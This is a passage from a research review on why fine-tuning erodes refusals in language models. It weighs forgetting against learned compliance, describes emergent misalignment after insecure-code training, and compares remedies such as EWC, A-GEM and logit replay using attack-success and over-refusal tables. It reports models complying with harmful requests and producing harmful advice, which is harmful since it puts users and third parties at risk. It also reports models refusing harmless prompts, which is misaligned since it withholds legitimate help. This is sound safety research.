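Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, also find that forgetting is concentrated in a few directions, though theirs are directions in the old task's outputs. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the idea of curvature to language models and reports that they forget less when learning new tasks if the pretraining method favors flatter regions. The researchers caution that fine-tuning may move a model too far for curvature to predict the damage, and that a flatter region may still be steep in the direction fine-tuning takes. They tested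 both possibilities on a model with only 60 million parameters.

None of these mechanisms is specific to safety. Refusals could still be unusually vulnerable to fine-tuning, since their sensitivity was more concentrated than that of science questions. To find out, researchers would need to measure how much of a single fine-tuning update lies in the directions that refusals are sensitive to, and compare that with how much lies in the directions that affect an equally well-learned skill in the same model.

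Experiments on five Llama and Qwen models suggest that safety and other skills depend on many of the same directions in weight space. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* identified the main directions in which alignment training had changed each model's weights. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on math and kept only the part of the update in those directions, it retained more of the new math skill than when they kept an equally large random part. The same was true of harmful behavior when they fine-tuned on harmful data. They also removed these directions from an update trained on a mix of math and harmful examples. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but math skill fell faster.

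## Does the model lose its refusals or learn to comply?

A model's attack success rate (ASR) can rise because training on something else weakens its refusals as a side effect, or because training rewards it for answering requests it would have refused. In the two-weight example, the first cause corresponds to overlap and the second to contradiction. Harmless data seem to weaken refusals mostly as a side effect, while harmful data teach compliance directly. The distinction isn't sharp, because a model can also learn to refuse less from harmless examples.

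### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations make different predictions about the data:

| Fine-tuning data | If refusals weaken as a side effect | If training teaches compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | ASR rises with the error on the new examples and their overlap with refusals | ASR rises mainly if the data include requests the model tends to refuse |
| Mixed | A few harmful examples add little to the damage | ASR rises with the number of harmful examples |
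| Harmful | ASR rises about as much as with equally unfamiliar harmless data | ASR rises faster and further than with such data |

Some evidence from fine-tuning on harmful data favors the view that the model learns to comply. In experiments by He and colleagues, 100 openly harmful examples did far more damage to safety than 100 random harmless ones. Yi and colleagues found that fine-tuning gradients conflicted more with safety gradients as the share of harmful examples in a mixture grew. But the harmless outliers that Guan and colleagues selected did about as much damage as openly harmful data, so the harmful data's unfamiliarity to the model could account for a good part of the difference.

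A model's responses to harmful requests depend only on the margin between its score for refusing and its score for answering, so they can't show whether fine-tuning lowered the first or raised the second. For example, if refusing starts at 6 and answering at 2, the margin falls from 4 to −2 whether training lowers the refusal score to 0 or raises the answer score to 8, and the refusal rate drops by the same amount. To tell these changes apart, researchers have to test other kinds of request or look inside the model.

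### Fewer refusals of harmless requests

A model that had learned only to answer harmful requests could go on refusing harmless ones that look suspicious. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this after fine-tuning models on their three ordinary tasks. They used 500 harmless prompts from a set called OR-Bench-hard and 250 from another called XSTest. These are the results before and after fine-tuning, in percent, averaged over three task orders for Llama and Mistral and taken from a single order for Gemma:

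| Model | Attack success rate | OR-Bench-hard refusals | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8 → 38.3 | 72.4 → 11.1 | 4.8 → 3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1 → 69.6 | 13.0 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1 → 15.4 | 79.0 → 60.6 | 16.0 → 18.0 |

Llama almost stopped refusing the OR-Bench-hard prompts. Refusals on XSTest barely changed, but Llama and Mistral refused so few of those prompts at the start that their refusal rates could not fall much.

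In Llama, a single shift away from refusing could explain the change on both harmful and harmless requests. Its refusal rate on 60 other harmful prompts fell from 97% to 64%. This is a drop of 2.9 in the log-odds of refusal, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), compared with 3.0 on the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-hard. The log-odds equal the margin when a model chooses at random between two openings, but the calculation is rough because it treats every prompt in a set as having the same margin. Mistral doesn't fit the pattern, since its log-odds fell by 2.7 on the harmful prompts and by only 1.3 on the harmless ones.

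The training tasks had nothing to do with suspicious requests. In a separate test, training on 5,000 code-completion examples alone raised the attack success rate by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama. This is consistent with the loss of refusals being a side effect of training. However, every training example showed the model responding without a refusal, so the model may have learned to do so in general. The fall in refusals of harmless requests therefore counts against the idea that the model learned specifically to comply with harmful requests, but not against the idea that it learned to answer everything.

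Measurements inside Llama suggest that fine-tuning weakened the original refusal mechanism without replacing it. Removing the fine-tuned model's refusal direction eliminated 65% of its remaining refusals, close to the 69% eliminated before fine-tuning, while the internal contrast between harmful and harmless prompts shrank by 12%. In Mistral, the contrast shrank by 28%, and removing the direction no longer reduced refusals. The Mistral result is hard to interpret because the fine-tuned model already refused only 15% of harmful prompts.

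### A refusal signal that gets outscored

Guo and colleagues looked for the two scores inside the version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 10,000 extra safety examples. A language model processes text in layers and normally converts only the last layer's activity into scores for the next token. A method called the logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer. The researchers used it to follow the refusal margin at the start of the response from layer to layer.

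After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still climbed, but the margin never became positive because the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. Guo and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal survives but a compliance signal overrides it.

Without a control, a rising score is weak evidence that safety training survived, because the scores of many plausible openings may rise as the model gets closer to producing its output. Applying the logit lens to the pretrained model, or to harmless requests, would show how much of the rise comes from safety training.

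The researchers then used activation patching to test which layers control the outcome. They ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same request, copied one layer's activity at the response position from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, and let the remaining layers finish. They measured the effect as the share of the lost margin that came back:

effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (aligned margin − fine-tuned margin)

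Copying from the aligned model to the fine-tuned one had an effect of 96.9% for the last layer. If the aligned margin were 4 and the fine-tuned margin −2, an effect of that size would bring the fine-tuned margin back to about 3.8. Copying in the other direction turned the aligned model's margin negative.

Copying the last layer would restore most of the margin no matter where the damage was, so the results for earlier layers are more useful. The effect grew with depth, which suggests that fine-tuning did not do all its damage in the early layers. But later layers also take in information from other positions in the request, where the activity still came from the fine-tuned model. A small effect at a middle layer could mean that the damage is in later layers, or that it enters from those other positions.

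Even if a compliance signal does override refusal, the loss could still be ordinary forgetting. The Alpaca examples contain no harmful requests, so a stronger tendency to answer could spread to harmful requests only through their overlap with harmless ones. Palit and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary facts, where a shift toward new answers hid old ones the model still had. Guo and colleagues use the term "catastrophic forgetting" only for their longer runs, in which general knowledge also declined.

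Fine-tuning on harmful data has a similar effect inside the model. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes five models fine-tuned on harmful code-generation data. Their probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, and their late layers favored agreement and code, whereas the aligned model's had favored refusals. The logit lens can thus show that a model favors compliance over refusal, but it can't show whether training rewarded harmful compliance or only strengthened answering in general.

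### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model could stop refusing because it no longer represents a request as harmful, or because it still does but answers anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the recognition of harm and the decision to refuse at two different positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat formatting that follows it.

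When the model mistakenly answered a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request resembled its activity for harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the prompt, its activity resembled that for harmless requests that it answered. The activity at the earlier position therefore seems to reflect harmfulness, and the activity at the later position seems to reflect the decision to refuse.

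Zhao and colleagues extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and added each to the model's activity. They asked the model whether a request such as how to make a cake could cause harm, and it could answer only "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The two directions clearly have different effects. But "No" is also a word of refusal, so the test can't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged.

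Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions were close together in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. Fine-tuning could therefore disrupt refusal in the late layers while leaving the model's recognition of harm intact.

When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal barely changed. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports a larger effect: directions related to harmfulness turned by 54.4° on average. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can still separate harmful from harmless requests along a direction that has turned. A direct comparison would measure both the angle and how well each fine-tuned model separates the two kinds of request.

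Calling the surviving signal "recognition" may also overstate it. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) confirmed in 15 models that the two positions carry different information. But the harmfulness signal became less reliable when they reworded the requests. In every model, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked the reworded requests better than the detector Zhao and colleagues built from this signal.

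Much of this signal could come from pretraining, since Lin and colleagues made a pretrained Llama-2 almost as safe as the aligned version using only a prompt. If safety training mainly connects an existing signal to refusal, fine-tuning may have removed most of what safety training added, even though the signal survived.

The separation between harmfulness and refusal could also explain why a loss of refusals on one topic spreads to others. In a forum post about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues suggest that refusal signals are much the same across topics, while harmfulness signals vary with the kind of harm. Training that weakens the shared refusal signal would then affect refusals on every topic.

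### What harmless examples can teach

Harmless examples don't contain the content of harmful answers, so a model that gives such answers after benign fine-tuning must be using abilities it already had. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) supports this with results from models whose weights were pruned before fine-tuning to reduce harmful output. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a harmfulness score of 0.300, and the pruned version had 0.036. The gap was smaller in larger models, such as Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 0.224 unpruned and 0.153 pruned.

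Harmless examples can still teach a model to refuse less. *Safety Offset Learning* found that training a model to answer harmless prompts it tends to refuse also weakens its refusal of harmful ones. Researchers could test how much this contributes to the safety loss from ordinary benign fine-tuning by removing every training request that the aligned model refuses. If safety eroded just as much without those requests, the loss would be mostly a side effect of fine-tuning rather than a result of learning to answer them.

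### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also lead to harmful behavior that nobody asked for. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful responses to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Domingues and colleagues consider this effect, called emergent misalignment, related to the loss of refusals but distinct from it, because the bad behavior extends far beyond answering harmful requests.

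The controls make ordinary forgetting an unlikely explanation on its own. As noted earlier, giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code prevented the effect, and according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Domingues and colleagues ran similar controls with eight open models and 12 datasets, pairing the same prompts with good responses instead of bad ones, and misalignment hardly rose. This shows that the bad responses caused the misalignment. It doesn't show that benign fine-tuning is always safe, because the models were trained for only one pass through the data at a low learning rate.

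### Giordani's case for erosion

Giordani argues that training on insecure code wears away alignment, and that the resulting misbehavior is a return of tendencies the pretrained model already had. Besides the similar outputs described earlier, Giordani offers evidence from the internals of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

The main test defines an alignment direction at each layer as the average difference between the aligned and pretrained models' activity on insecure code. In the early layers, the misaligned model's activity along this direction stayed close to the aligned model's. In deeper layers, it moved toward the pretrained model's. But a model can approach its pretrained state along one direction while moving away from it along thousands of others. The test also used insecure code, which the misaligned model had learned to write, so it may be weak evidence of how the model answers ordinary questions.

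Giordani also found that alignment training had changed the model's activity in similar ways on insecure code and on toxic conversations. One of the main directions of change for code closely matched the main direction for toxic text. If good behavior in both settings depends on a shared direction, damage from code training could spread to conversation. But learning a new bad behavior along that direction would explain the spread equally well.

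Another argument comes from comparing gradients from insecure code with and without a legitimate reason in the request. The answers are identical, yet Giordani found that the two sets of gradients often pointed in opposite directions. Giordani subtracted the average gradient before comparing them, which may partly explain this result. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) point almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exactly opposite. The comparison shows that the request affects what the model would learn, but it can't establish that one dataset reverses alignment while the other reinforces it.

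### Later evidence on erosion

If misaligned models had simply reverted, they should behave like their pretrained versions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared the two question by question, using Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. On 320 questions about harmful topics, all seven misaligned models had harmlessness scores that differed significantly from the pretrained model's. On 1,414 general questions, three of the five models tested differed significantly. The correlation between misaligned and pretrained scores averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Results also depended on the training data, which full reversion would not predict. Some pretrained influence remains, but it is too weak to support Giordani's stronger claim.

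The same paper notes that Betley and colleagues also saw signs of emergent misalignment in a pretrained model. That model had no alignment training to lose, so erosion can't be the whole explanation.

Changes in models' internal features suggest that misalignment training causes both a loss and a gain. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after this training. Features related to deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas became stronger, while features related to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Adjusting single features produced misalignment in up to 62% of an aligned model's responses. The researchers traced these features to pretraining documents, many of them stories about villains. This supports part of Giordani's account, since the material for the bad behavior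 comes from pretraining. But the training strengthened villain-related features selectively, so the models did not return to their pretrained state, in which villains were one kind of character among many.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes a different loss. In four model families, harmful fine-tuning made models more extreme and less consistent when they played assigned characters. In Qwen3-235B, the internal representations of those characters also became less varied than in the original model or a benign control. A pretrained model has to imitate many kinds of writer, so simply returning to the pretrained state should not reduce this variety.

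*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect as ordinary generalization. The closer a test question was to the training data in the original model's representations, the more harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 model and dataset combinations. The paper found no general misalignment direction that transferred between models, although *Follow the Gradient* cites evidence that different fine-tuned models converge on a common one. Overlap matters in this account too, but it spreads a new behavior rather than damage to an old one.

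*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment, the effect all these findings depend on, was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately. A quick reversal is therefore poor evidence that the model's alignment survived fine-tuning.

### Where "forgetting" fits

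"Forgetting" fits best when ordinary training on code, summaries or science questions weakens refusals. Nothing in that data contradicts the old behavior, and Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful and harmless requests declined together. A model that has forgotten to refuse in this sense may still recognize harm.

"Forgetting" is a less apt word when harmless data include many prompts that the model would have refused. The model is then learning a new response to those prompts, and its harmful compliance comes partly from applying that response too broadly. Openly harmful data directly train the model to comply instead of refusing, so "overwriting" is more accurate. Mixed data can cause both forgetting and overwriting, and ASR alone can't show how much of the damage comes from each. Replacing the harmful examples with equally unfamiliar harmless ones would show roughly how much the harmful content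 adds.

Emergent misalignment is mostly learned. Weaker safety features may make it easier to learn, and much of the misaligned behavior comes from pretraining, but the controls show that a model becomes misaligned only when it is fine-tuned on bad examples.

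## Which remedies for forgetting also preserve safety?

Several standard remedies for forgetting also preserve refusals when the fine-tuning data are harmless. The most reliable is replaying safety examples with the aligned model's stored outputs, which still worked when 30% of the fine-tuning data were harmful. Penalizing changes to important weights was much less effective. At best, a remedy for forgetting keeps the model as it was before fine-tuning, including any faults it already had.

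The overlapping case in the earlier two-weight model shows how most of these methods work. The model must learn to output 0 on (1, 0) while still outputting 1 on (1, 1). Plain training moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5), which halves the output on (1, 1). Weights of (0, 1) would give the correct output on both inputs.

### Penalties on important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to the weights that the old task depends on. Training minimizes

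*L*ₙ + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²

where *L*ₙ is the loss on the new data, *w*ᵢ is the current value of a weight, *a*ᵢ is its value in the aligned model, and *F*ᵢ is its Fisher information for the safety data. The penalty works like a spring on each weight, stiffer for the weights that matter more, and *λ* sets the overall stiffness. A developer needs the safety data only once, to calculate *F*. With EWC, a network learned a long series of digit-recognition tasks with only a modest rise in errors. When every spring was equally stiff, the network could not learn the second task properly.

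In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally to the old answer. If *F* and *λ* are 1 and the loss is half the squared error, training stops at (0.25, 0.5), where the new answer is 0.25 instead of 0 and the old one is 0.75 instead of 1. Raising *λ* to 9 brings the old answer up to 0.95 but leaves the new one at 0.45. EWC never reaches (0, 1), which would make both answers correct, because nothing pushes the second weight up to offset the fall in the first, and the penalty would resist that rise.

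Fisher information can also be a poor guide to a weight's importance. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) notes that it shrinks toward zero when a model is confident, the same effect that complicates Guo and colleagues' measurements of sensitivity. EWC's penalty is therefore weakest for the refusals that the model has learned best. Those refusals start with a wide margin, but the penalty's coefficients don't increase as training narrows it.

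### Distillation on the new data

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, use no old data at all. Their method (LwF) records the old network's outputs on the new task's images, then trains the network to keep those outputs while it learns the new task. In Alssum and colleagues' version for language models, training minimizes

*L*ₙ + *β* · mean of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*ₐ(*x*)‖²

where *x* is one of the customer's examples, *h* is the current model's activity in the last layer, *h*ₐ is the aligned model's, and *β* sets the strength.

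Li and Hoiem acknowledge that images from the new task may represent the old task poorly. The problem is worse for safety when a model is fine-tuned on, for example, math problems, because they contain no harmful requests. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) can then protect refusals only indirectly, by limiting how much the model changes overall.

### Gradient projection

A-GEM, a method from Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, uses stored examples of the old task to correct each update. It compares the gradient for the new data, *g*ₙ, with the gradient for a random batch of stored safety examples, *g*ₛ. If their dot product is negative, it replaces *g*ₙ with

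*g*ₙ − [(*g*ₙ·*g*ₛ)/(*g*ₛ·*g*ₛ)] *g*ₛ

In the earlier example of a conflict, *g*ₛ was (1, 2) and *g*ₙ was (3, −2). The corrected gradient is (3.2, −1.6), which is at right angles to *g*ₛ, so a small step along it hardly changes the safety loss.

In the two-weight model, A-GEM does nothing at first, because the old answer is exactly right and its gradient is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update lowers the old answer to 0.95. From then on, the correction raises the second weight as fast as the first one falls, which keeps the old answer at 0.95 but does not undo the initial drop. Training ends at (0, 0.95).

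It also protects only the average loss over the stored examples. Training can therefore make some refusals less likely without raising that average, if it makes others more likely.

### Replay with stored outputs

Ordinary replay trains the model again on old prompts and their original answers. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, proposed dark experience replay (DER), which stores the model's earlier logits for the old examples and trains the model to match them:

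*L*ₙ + *λ* · mean of ‖*f*(*x*) − *z*‖²

Here *x* is a stored safety example, *z* is the aligned model's logits for it, and *f*(*x*) is the current model's logits. The text of a refusal gives only the next token, while the logits also show how the aligned model scored that token against every alternative. A variant, DER++, also trains on the original answers.

In the two-weight model, the stored output for (1, 1) is 1. Only the weights (0, 1) bring both parts of the loss to zero, so training converges to them for any positive *λ*. DER corrects the old answer more strongly the further it drifts, so unlike A-GEM, DER repairs damage.

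### Merging

*MagMax* (Marczak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2024) leaves training unchanged and combines models afterward. It calculates how much each weight has changed from its pretrained value, once after the old task and again after the new one, and keeps the change that is larger in magnitude. It then multiplies the kept changes by a constant and adds them to the pretrained weights. If safety training changed two weights by 0.4 and −0.3, and the total changes after fine-tuning are 0.1 and −0.5, the merged changes are 0.4 and −0.5 before scaling. The method needs copies of the pretrained and aligned models but no safety data.

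Marczak and colleagues tested the idea that the largest changes from fine-tuning matter most. In an image model, keeping only the largest 20% of the changes gave results similar to full fine-tuning. In a series of image tasks, merging reduced forgetting of the first task from 25.7% to 9.8%.

MagMax keeps large changes from fine-tuning, even though these may be the ones that damage refusals. *Tunable MAGMAX* (2026) objects that the method does not account for how important each task is. A developer who cares more about safety than about a customer's task has no direct way to set that preference.

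### Six methods on one model

Alssum and colleagues ran the main comparison of these methods. They started with the pretrained Llama-2-7B and trained it on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on math problems, film reviews labeled as positive or negative, or Python code. The methods that store safety examples kept 250 when the model was fine-tuned on math or reviews, and 500 when it was fine-tuned on code. They also tested Refresh Learning, a form of replay that partly unlearns each batch before learning it.

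The table gives attack success rates (ASR) averaged over three lists of harmful requests, with the score on the new task in parentheses, all in percent:

| Method | Math | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 (24.8) | 6.2 (95.4) | 46.4 (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8 (23.8) | 1.6 (92.2) | 8.7 (8.5) |
| MagMax | 16.0 (22.8) | 2.2 (90.4) | 9.3 (14.6) |
| LwF | 2.7 (20.4) | 2.1 (94.5) | 4.3 (18.9) |
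| A-GEM | 0.9 (22.6) | 1.6 (95.4) | 0.4 (20.7) |
| DER | 0.5 (22.0) | 0.7 (94.4) | 0.5 (18.9) |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 (22.0) | 0.2 (87.3) | 0.0 (20.1) |

All six methods reduced the damage on every task, but EWC failed in two ways. After math training, the model still answered almost half of the harmful requests. After code training, it kept most of its refusals but scored less than half as well on code as the model given ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to EWC's known difficulty in balancing stability and plasticity. A stronger penalty might have protected refusals better during math training, but learning the code would have required a weaker one. EWC's weak penalties on changes to the weights behind well-learned refusals may also have contributed, though nobody measured them in this model.

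MagMax had a similar problem with code, where it lowered the model's score by about 30%. Alssum and colleagues suggest that picking weights after training is a poor way to balance conflicting goals. MagMax also chooses each weight separately, so it can break up sets of changes that worked only in combination.

LwF preserved refusals surprisingly well for a method that uses no harmful requests. It also had the lowest math score in the table, which fits the idea that it protects refusals by limiting how much the model changes overall.

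The three methods that store safety examples kept the attack success rate below 2% on every task. They had an advantage over the other methods because they used those examples throughout fine-tuning. On harmless data, A-GEM best balanced safety and task performance, matching the performance of plain fine-tuning on reviews and code.

### When some of the data are harmful

Alssum and colleagues then replaced part of each dataset with harmful requests and answers. These are the attack success rates after training on math, in percent:

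| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | not tested | not tested |
| LwF | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

A-GEM's rise to 16.6% is what we would expect from a method that prevents damage but does not repair it. Harmful examples weaken refusals much more than math problems do. Each correction relies on a small random batch of stored examples and works only for small steps, so it misses some of the weakening, which builds up over many updates. A-GEM also makes no correction when the dot product is positive, and Ham and colleagues found that it can be positive on average even when training on data that is half harmful destroys safety.

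LwF collapses for a different reason. When the data include harmful requests, its two objectives conflict, because the new data train the model to answer those requests while the penalty keeps its activity close to that of a model that would refuse. Alssum and colleagues cite earlier findings that distillation is difficult when the new data differ greatly from what the original model learned. As with other sudden collapses in refusals, the jump between 10% and 20% may exaggerate the change inside the model.

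The LwF results need checking, however. In the main tables, LwF's attack success rates are the same for harmless data and for 10% harmful data in all three tasks, and two of the three task scores also match. So many matches are unlikely to occur by chance. If they come from a copying error, LwF's apparent resistance to a small amount of harmful data is unproven.

DER lasted because its stored examples directly oppose the harmful ones. It also needed few of them. With 10% harmful data, cutting the stored set from 250 examples to 50 raised ASR only from 2.3% to 3.5%. SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the training data without storing logits, had an ASR of 5.8% under the same conditions, so most of DER's benefit may come from replaying safety examples rather than storing logits.

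DER also kept ASR low in two other models. After the math training, Mistral-7B had an ASR of 7.1% with DER and 83.7% without protection, and Gemma-2B had 4.0% and 78.8%. LwF held ASR to 12.5% in Mistral, but the model solved only 36.6% of the math problems, compared with 49.8% after plain fine-tuning.

### The same methods on ordinary tasks

Alssum and colleagues did not measure whether the same methods work best for ordinary skills, as a shared cause would predict, but Buzzega and colleagues tested most of them on images. In one test, a network learned the ten CIFAR-10 object categories two at a time and then had to choose among all ten. In another, it learned to read digits at 20 different rotations, one after another. The methods with a memory stored 200 examples. These are the average accuracies at the end, in percent:

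| Method | CIFAR-10 categories | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6 | 67.7 |
| EWC (online version) | 19.5 | 77.4 |
| LwF | 19.6 | not tested |
| A-GEM | 20.0 | 81.9 |
| Ordinary replay | 44.8 | 85.0 |
| DER | 61.9 | 90.0 |
| All data at once | 92.2 | 95.8 |

DER did best in both tests, and EWC helped little or not at all, much as with refusals. Buzzega and colleagues suspect that EWC's importance scores, calculated after an early task, become unreliable as the weights change.

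LwF and A-GEM fit the pattern less well. They failed completely on the CIFAR-10 categories but preserved refusals well after harmless fine-tuning. This may be because each new pair of categories trains the network never to give the earlier answers, which is more like training on harmful data than on math. Consistent with this, A-GEM protected refusals less well on harmful data. The rankings therefore give some support to a shared cause, but they come from very different networks and tasks.

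### Training on refusals or matching old outputs

DER's low attack success rate came with more over-refusal. In Alssum and colleagues' test with 10% harmful data, the math model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that look suspicious, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for plain fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the extra safety data made the model oversensitive. But their comparison does not include the aligned model before fine-tuning, so DER may only have preserved over-refusal that was already there.

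Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested these possibilities separately in October 2026. They stored 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers, and added all 500 to the 5,000 examples of each task in their three-task sequences. They compared training the model on the text of the stored responses, training it to match its original logits for them (DER), doing both (DER++), and doing neither.

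The averages over three task orders are as follows, in percent. The last two columns give refusals of harmless prompts:

| Model and method | Attack success rate | OR-Bench-hard refusals | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B: original | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Trained on responses | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 |
| Matched logits | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
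| Llama-3-8B: original | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| No replay | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Trained on responses | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Matched logits | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Training on the responses almost eliminated harmful compliance in Mistral but made it refuse two thirds of the harmless OR-Bench-hard prompts. Matching its logits kept both rates within about five points of their starting values. The same difference appeared in two more runs of one task order with different random seeds, and in a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B. Replay did not stop the models from learning the new tasks. Mistral's code scores, for example, were between 53 and 54 with every method.

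Both kinds of training used the same stored prompts, and the original model had refused the harmful ones and answered the harmless ones. The two kinds of training differ in the refusal probability they aim for. Suppose the original model opens its response to a stored prompt with a refusal 80% of the time. Training on the refusal's text keeps raising that probability toward 100%, which widens the margin, and the increase probably spreads to similar prompts. Matching the original model's logits pulls the probability back to 80% whether it has risen or fallen.

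Only the matching method is a remedy for forgetting in the strict sense. Its success is good evidence that a model can learn new tasks without losing its refusals. But a perfect remedy would also preserve the original model's faults. Mistral would still answer 52.1% of harmful requests, and Llama would still refuse 72.4% of the OR-Bench-hard prompts, as they did before fine-tuning. Preserving the original behavior is therefore enough only if the model was well aligned. A developer with a poorly aligned model needs new safety training and has to watch for over-refusal.

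Changing which examples are stored can reduce this over-refusal. For Mistral with both kinds of training, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the usual mix with one that was half harmful and half harmless prompts. The even mix lowered refusals on OR-Bench-hard by 11 points in one task order and 15 in another, while ASR rose by 6 points and 1 point respectively.

They also tested SafeLoRA, which is applied after fine-tuning and projects some of the weight changes onto the directions in which alignment training had moved the weights. In Llama, it lowered ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised refusals on OR-Bench-hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. Both figures moved a little over halfway back to the original model's. SafeLoRA may therefore have undone part of the fine-tuning rather than added caution, but the researchers did not test whether the model kept its new skills. At the same setting, SafeLoRA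 did not help Mistral.

### The refusal direction as a guide

Some methods try to preserve safety by preserving the internal direction linked to refusal. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, however, how much that direction changed did not predict how safe a model was. In Mistral, it turned by more than 40° both without replay and after training on responses, with average cosine similarities to the original direction of 0.74 and 0.72. Yet the attack success rate (ASR) was 69.6% without replay and 1.0% after training on responses.

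Preserving the direction did not guarantee that behavior was preserved either. When Mistral had both kinds of training, the similarity was 0.96, almost as high as the 0.98 from matching alone, but its refusals of OR-Bench-hard prompts rose from 13.0% to 60.5%.

In Llama, training on responses seems to have produced refusals that depend on something other than the refusal direction. Removing the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6% of its refusals, compared with 71% after matching. The researchers caution that they tested only one direction at one layer, so others might account for the rest. A method that protected only the original direction would still not have protected whatever these refusals depend on.

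### Safety training that erodes skills

Safety training can cause a model to lose skills, as in the drop in Llama's exam scores described earlier. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats part of this loss as interference and uses gradient projection to protect the model's skills.

They calculate one gradient for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each from about 200 examples. They then remove from every safety update the part that lies along these gradients:

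*g*ₛ − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*ₛ)

where *g*ₛ is the safety gradient and the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the skill gradients. A-GEM makes a correction only when two gradients conflict, while this method always removes the shared part, even when it would have improved the skill. Like A-GEM, it uses only the slope of the loss and so ignores damage from curvature.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by direct preference optimization. These are some of the scores for Qwen, where higher is better on every test:

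| Version of Qwen | StrongReject (safety) | WildChat (safety) | IFEval (following instructions) | SimpleQA (facts) | MMLU (exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| With projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |
| With 10,000 general examples mixed in | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |

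Projection prevented almost all of the loss in following instructions and reduced safety only slightly. Mixing in general examples, the equivalent of replay, left the model much less safe, so here the remedy interfered with learning the new behavior. Projection reduced safety more clearly in Llama, where it raised the instruction score from 43.3 to 57.7 but lowered the WildChat safety score from 59.4 to 45.8.

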